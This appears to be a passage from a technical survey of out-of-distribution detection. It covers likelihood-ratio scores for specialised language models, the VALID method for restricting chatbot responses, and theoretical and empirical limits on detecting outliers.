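The results for naive Bayes show that, on this task, a simple model of spam is a more useful proxy for the outliers than a much stronger model of general language. Naive Bayes is also a likelihood ratio, because it compares a message's probability under a model of legitimate messages with its probability under a model of spam. Both models treat the words in a message as independent. Yet naive Bayes beats the ratio of two Llama 2 models on all four collections when the Llama proxy has seen no examples labelled as spam.

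### Four scores for question answering

A developer may want a specialised chatbot to reject questions outside its field, or to pass them to a general model, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Questions are often too short to reveal much about their source, but the fine-tuned model's answer can provide more evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. It answered that 30 of the 50 states have them, converted this to 60% and back to 30 states, and gave "30" as its final answer.

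For a question q and an answer a sampled from the fine-tuned model, there are four possible scores. In the convention used here, with p_ft for the fine-tuned model and p_pre for the pretrained one, they are

- question only: log p_ft(q) − log p_pre(q)
- answer only: log p_ft(a) − log p_pre(a)
- question and answer together: log p_ft(q, a) − log p_pre(q, a)
- answer given the question: log p_ft(a | q) − log p_pre(a | q)

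The last score equals the score for question and answer together minus the question-only score. The answer-only score is computed on the answer without the question.

Zhang and colleagues tested all four on three specialised models with 7 billion parameters. The in-distribution data come from GSM8K and MATH (mathematical problems), CaseHOLD (law) and PubMedQA (medical research). The outliers are general questions from SQuAD and BoolQ, and questions about everyday physical tasks from PIQA. The table gives AUROC.

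| In-distribution questions | Outliers | Question only | Answer only | Together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SQuAD | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.688 |
| GSM8K | BoolQ | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| GSM8K | PIQA | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MATH | SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MATH | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MATH | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
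| CaseHOLD | SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| CaseHOLD | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| CaseHOLD | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| PubMedQA | SQuAD | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| PubMedQA | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

No score is best in every domain. For mathematics, the score for the answer given the question does best on five of the six pairs, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistently better than the others. On legal questions, it does worse than guessing, and the answer-only score is best. On medical questions, the score for the question alone is enough. A developer would need examples of outliers to know which score to use. Without them, the answer-only score is the safest choice, because its lowest AUROC, with a larger MetaMath model, is 0.496, about the same as guessing.

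The score for the answer given the question has a simple interpretation. Because the fine-tuned model generates the answer, the average score over many sampled answers to the same question is

E[log p_ft(a | q) − log p_pre(a | q)] = KL(p_ft(· | q) ‖ p_pre(· | q))

This divergence measures how much fine-tuning has changed the model's answers to a question, so the score works if fine-tuning changes answers to in-domain questions more than answers to other questions. Fine-tuning changed MetaMath's answers to mathematical problems a lot by adding detailed calculations, while some of its answers to general questions remain ordinary. The legal model's AUROC of 0.005 means that fine-tuning changed its answers to PIQA questions more than its answers to legal questions. Answer length may contribute, because the divergence adds up over tokens and so tends to be larger for a long conversational answer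 than for a short legal one.

The question-only score can also fail because developers often fine-tune chatbots to predict only the answers in their training data. A model trained this way has not learned which questions are typical of its domain, so p_ft(q) is a poor estimate of the in-distribution density of questions.

### Restricting what a chatbot can say

Emde and colleagues use a language-model ratio to check a chatbot's responses instead of its inputs. They want to stop users from tricking a specialised chatbot into answering questions outside its field. Their method, VALID, uses a capable general model, L, and a small guide model, G, which they train from scratch on in-domain text. It works as follows:

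1. L generates a response y to the user's prompt x.
2. The system computes log2 L(y | x) − log2 G(y) and divides it by the number of tokens, N.
3. If the result is at most k, the user receives the response. Otherwise L tries again.
4. After T rejected responses, the system declines to answer.

Here G is the model of in-distribution data and L is the proxy. Every response that the detector scores comes from L, so L, unlike the other proxies in this section, is not a guess.

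The test also limits what any prompt can achieve. An accepted response satisfies L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y), and each of the T attempts produces y with probability L(y | x). The probability that the user receives y is therefore at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

G never sees the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise this limit.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as L and a guide model about one-fortieth of its size. The out-of-domain texts were answers to general questions from SQuAD. The best threshold rejected 99% of out-of-domain responses and 1% of medical ones. A stricter threshold, which kept the limit for every out-of-domain response in the test set below 10^−5, rejected 15% of medical responses and lowered the system's score on PubMedQA from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10^−10, the score fell to 47.7%.

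The limit applies to each response separately, not to the chance that the chatbot gives some out-of-domain response. Any single long response is already improbable. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10^−30. Emde and colleagues therefore also compare the limit with the response's probability under L. With a threshold that rejected 10% of medical responses, the limit for the median out-of-domain response was about 10^24 times lower than its probability under L.

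Because the guide scores the response without the prompt, VALID can accept a response that suits the domain but not the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax-advice chatbot that may answer "Once a year" when asked how often to file a tax report. The same answer would pass the test if the user had asked how often to shower. They suggest fine-tuning L to repeat the subject of the question in its answers, so that the response scored by the guide would include the word "shower".

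## What can be guaranteed when the real outliers are unknown

Emde and colleagues can limit out-of-domain responses because their system generates every response it checks. When inputs come from outside the system, the distribution of outliers is unknown, and in-distribution data alone can guarantee a detector's false-alarm rate but not the share of outliers it catches. For example, if a designer sets the threshold at the 50th-lowest score among 999 held-out in-distribution inputs, the detector will wrongly flag 5% of new in-distribution inputs on average, whatever the score measures.

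### Every score fails on some outliers

Take any continuous score, meaning one for which in-distribution inputs practically never tie. Let u(x) be the share of in-distribution inputs that score below x. For in-distribution inputs, u takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Now suppose the outliers are in-distribution inputs from the upper half of scores, so that u runs evenly from 1/2 to 1 and averages 3/4. An outlier scores below a share 1 − u of in-distribution inputs, which gives

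AUROC = E_out[1 − u(x)] = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25

The AUROC is 0.005 if the outliers come only from the top 1% of scores, and 0.75 if they come from the lower half. More generally, if we divide the in-distribution data into groups and treat each group in turn as the outliers, the average AUROC, weighted by group size, is exactly 0.5, so an AUROC above 0.5 on one group means an AUROC below 0.5 on at least one other.

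Whether such inputs should count as outliers is debatable. A classifier has seen many like them in training and should label them about as reliably as before. Only their frequency has changed, and detecting that requires a batch of inputs. For example, 20 in-distribution inputs would all fall in the upper half less than one time in a million.

The upper-half inputs are outliers by the usual definition, though, because they come from a different distribution. The narrow normal distribution in the first section is a similar case, because its density is nowhere more than ten times that of the training data. Anyone who doesn't count the upper-half inputs as outliers should also hesitate to use that example as evidence against likelihood.

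Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result. They construct outliers that differ from in-distribution data only in which inputs receive each score. The distribution of scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. In their example, in-distribution data are points on a plane whose two coordinates are independent draws from N(0, 1). They create outliers by moving each point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Likelihood depends only on that distance, so it cannot detect the change even with a perfect model, but a detector that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would catch every outlier.

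Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about the outliers. This applies to likelihood ratios too, because each is optimal only for the outlier distribution it assumes. In their view, comparing ratios is useful only after researchers agree on the family of outliers.

### Estimation error or the wrong proxy

Zhang and colleagues still defend the use of likelihood on the image datasets where it fails. They object to explanations based on the typical set, such as those of Nalisnick and colleagues and of *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020). These explanations start from the observation that a model's typical set may differ from its region of highest density. For them to hold for the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, images of house numbers would have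 to be possible but extremely rare samples from it.

If the two distributions overlap in this way, no detector can separate them perfectly. A wrong model can also detect outliers better than the true one. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a pretrained Glow network as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller network was a worse density model, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the pretrained network, but it detected CelebA portraits with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96.

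Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time. The typical set of long sequences contains those with about 75% heads and excludes the all-heads sequence, even though it is the most probable. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability.

They think it more plausible that the distributions do not overlap, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with unlimited samples. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested. If it holds, the true density of every house number is zero, and a model that gives one a high density is wrong.

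The error can be tiny, as it was for Kamkari and colleagues' needle-shaped component. Suppose the training distribution gives a million images equal probability. A model that moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability to 100 other images makes each of them slightly more probable than any training image.

Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST images while lowering that of MNIST digits. AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. The architecture can therefore represent a good detector, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) suggest that flows fail because they learn local pixel correlations that are not specific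 to the training images.

Zhang and Wischik blame the criterion instead, since even with a perfect model of p_in, one cannot tell which of two distributions produced an input. The disagreement depends on whether the distributions overlap. If they are disjoint and the densities are exact, likelihood detects every outlier, and so does a ratio to any proxy that gives the outliers some probability. With exact densities, the choice among such proxies therefore matters only if the distributions overlap.

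Likelihood ratios have succeeded on images, but this doesn't show that the second model describes the outliers, because it can also help when its errors cancel those of the first. The Tiny Images ratio is evidence of cancellation, since its scores were larger than exact densities could produce and its ranking reversed when the two models had different architectures.

The PixelCNN++ experiment is consistent with both accounts. It shows that the model's error can be corrected, but the correction required examples of the outliers. A designer without such examples must rely on the architecture or a proxy to determine the density where there are no training data, and either choice implies an assumption about outliers.

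### Which restrictions make detection learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when more training data would bring a detector close to the best possible one. Their learner sees only labelled in-distribution data. They call detection learnable for a family of possible in-distribution and outlier distributions if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error for every member, at a rate that does not depend on the member.

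The learner does not know the share of outliers, α, so it needs a single classifier that is nearly optimal for every α. This leads to a necessary condition. Writing R_in and R_out for the error rates on the two kinds of input, and R_α for the overall error rate, the condition is

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

The upper-half outliers violate the condition. Its right side is zero, because accepting everything makes R_in zero and flagging everything makes R_out zero. But a single detector must either accept the upper half, with overall error α, or flag it, with overall error (1 − α)/2. When a third of inputs are outliers, both errors are 1/3. Fang and colleagues prove that such overlap rules out learnability whenever the detector can reach zero error on each group separately.

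Requiring the two distributions to be disjoint does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, and a detector that accepted only images it had already seen would eventually succeed. But the guarantee has little practical value, because there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels.

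A more useful result requires the in-distribution data and outliers together to cover the input space fairly evenly. The density of an equal mixture of the two, relative to some fixed reference measure, must lie between 1/b and b everywhere. The detector must also be able to separate the two groups perfectly and must not be too flexible.

Even coverage limits the share of outliers a detector can accept. Suppose the detector accepts a region no larger than the true in-distribution region and misses a share ε of in-distribution data. The part it misses has a volume of at most bε/2, so it accepts at most that much volume outside the true region. Outliers there have a density of at most 2b, so the detector accepts at most a share b²ε of all outliers, or 4% if b is 2 and ε is 1%. The reference measure stands in for the real distributions, and the guarantee weakens as they depart from it.

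Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) later adapted the theory to commonly used evaluation metrics. They again proved impossibility theorems and found conditions under which detection is learnable.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by letting the amount of training data depend on the distribution. The table shows which restrictions suffice under each definition. "Bounded" means the in-distribution region has a known maximum width.

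| Restriction | Data needed may depend on the distribution | One amount of data for all |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Separated by more than a known distance τ | Learnable | Learnable if bounded |
| Disjoint, and either density is smooth to a known degree | Learnable | Learnable if bounded |
| Disjoint, in-distribution region convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
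| Disjoint and convex, in-distribution data have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even if bounded |

Assuming that outliers and in-distribution data don't overlap is not enough for a guarantee, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many such pairs of distributions, and the outliers could lie between the training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a fraction α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair. This bound is 25% when half of the inputs are outliers. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, using a problem in which the detector only has to exclude one point from the interval between 0 and 1. The class of possible detectors is very simple, but an algorithm cannot learn from in-distribution data which point to exclude.

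If every outlier is known to lie more than a distance τ from the in-distribution data, the detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and never accept an outlier. False alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the in-distribution region, but in many dimensions this can take an impossible amount of data. If images filled a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 2τ, covering it would take at least 2^3,072 examples, or about 10^925. Real images vary in far fewer ways, so they require fewer examples, and a good feature space reduces the number further. The designer still has to know τ.

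Smoothness has a similar effect to a gap. The outlier density is zero throughout the in-distribution region and can rise only gradually outside it, so few outliers lie close to the training examples. This gives a guarantee for some near outliers, which Fang and colleagues had left open. As with τ, in-distribution data cannot show whether the outliers meet the condition.

### Different domains or new content

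These theorems take the two distributions as given, but researchers disagree about which differences a detector should respond to. Zhang and Wischik treat detection as telling two domains apart, in this case p_in and the proxy. Others want a detector to flag new semantic content, such as an unknown disease, but ignore a new scanner.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate semantic shifts, which introduce new classes, from covariate shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged. They argue that a system should often handle covariate shifts instead of flagging them. Training a classifier to detect outliers can make it worse at handling these shifts. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, its accuracy under covariate shifts fell by over 10%.

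Li and colleagues also show why density is a poor guide to content. Suppose half of the training images show dogs from 1,000 equally common breeds and half show cats from ten. A model that captures the frequency of each breed makes any one dog breed 100 times less probable than any one cat breed, so a detector based on likelihood flags dogs first, which doesn't help a designer who wants to detect other animals. They recommend modelling only the distinctions that matter, such as dog versus cat, and acknowledge that the user has to define what counts as OOD.

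In a likelihood ratio, the proxy can help cancel differences unrelated to the content of interest. If it mixes the same dogs and cats with other animals, the breed frequencies cancel. When images come from a new scanner, a proxy trained on scans from many hospitals may assign them fairly high probability, so the ratio flags them. If the proxy's data come from the original scanner, both models may assign the new images similarly low probability, so the ratio depends more on content. Zhang and Wischik's definition therefore allows for semantic detection, but only if the designer can find a proxy that shares everything except the content of interest.

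### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors that use a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes. Some of these detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and others test whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither kind tests whether the input came from another distribution.

In one experiment, a network was trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested with dogs as outliers. Its training did not require it to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of only 0.537. The same study also included tests of 14 ImageNet models on three outlier sets. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, a detector based on the highest class probability accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers.

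To estimate the best result that any detector could get from a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet images and outliers. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of near outliers, was more than 0.05 short of perfect. This doesn't show that the gap is irreducible, as they claim, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

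They extend the critique to density models with experiments in which a worse model detects outliers better. In the simplest experiment, in-distribution data follow N(0, 1), outliers follow N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1). The exact model (μ = 0) gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ far to the left makes the model fit the data very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value, because the model's likelihood then falls from left to right across the data, as the true likelihood ratio does.

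The improvement depends on knowing where the outliers are. If they followed N(−2, 1) instead, the badly wrong model would score 0.079 and the exact model would still score 0.855.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images. They fitted a normal distribution to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of in-distribution data fell at every step, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. With RealNVP flows trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, the least accurate models detected outliers poorly, but past a certain point detection got worse as likelihoods improved.

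Zhang and colleagues had used their example of a worse model detecting outliers better as an argument against overlap, while Li and colleagues treat theirs as evidence against density itself. The real-image results don't show which reading is right, because likelihood on held-out training classes is weak evidence of a model's accuracy where the outliers lie.

Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input is OOD given x, which ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Their critique therefore supports the ratio in principle, but the designer must still find a proxy.

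Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. A detector tested on scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 with memos as the outliers, but both the model's training data and the data used to fit the detector contained memos. This is a real case of in-distribution inputs relabelled as outliers, as in the upper-half construction. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

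The response otherwise agrees with Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without this fault, a linear classifier given labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it.

### Test outliers and how far a proxy generalises

Even a correctly built benchmark assumes a particular outlier distribution. A detector's average AUROC over several outlier sets equals its AUROC on an equal mixture of those sets. Ranking detectors by average AUROC therefore identifies the best one for that mixture, but the outliers a deployed system encounters may be very different.

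The test sets can also contain mistakes. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, who found that in some widely used outlier sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet's own classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the test counts it as an error.

Using validation outliers to choose settings adds another assumption. Ren and colleagues used simulated outliers to choose a noise rate, which worked on digits but not on letters. Li and colleagues found the same problem when choosing features. Keeping only the 32 feature directions most useful for detecting ImageNet-OOD improved Mahalanobis distance on that set but made it much worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals.

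Few studies test one proxy systematically against many kinds of outlier. Li and colleagues came close when they trained a classifier on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers, and tested it on the remaining 96 classes. It classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

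Broader proxies don't help with every kind of outlier either. In another of their experiments, outlier exposure with a varied set of photographs improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection on most of six outlier sets but not on MNIST digits. Choi and colleagues found similar failures with synthetic outliers. Zhang and Wischik suggest that real auxiliary data generalise better than altered training data because the real data overlap more with the test outliers.

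If the real outliers' density is nowhere more than C times the proxy's, a detector that accepts a fraction m of proxy samples accepts at most a fraction Cm of the real outliers. This bound follows from integrating both densities over the region the detector accepts, and it holds for any score.

The guarantee is weak when the real outliers are a small part of a broad proxy. CIFAR-100 makes up about one in 1,322 of the pictures in Tiny Images, so C is about 1,322. CIFAR-10 makes up the same share, so a detector that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepts enough of the proxy to make the bound on the share of outliers it accepts at least 95%. The designer would first have to remove CIFAR-10 from the proxy. Even then, to guarantee catching half of the CIFAR-100 images, the detector could accept at most about one in 2,600 of the remaining pictures.
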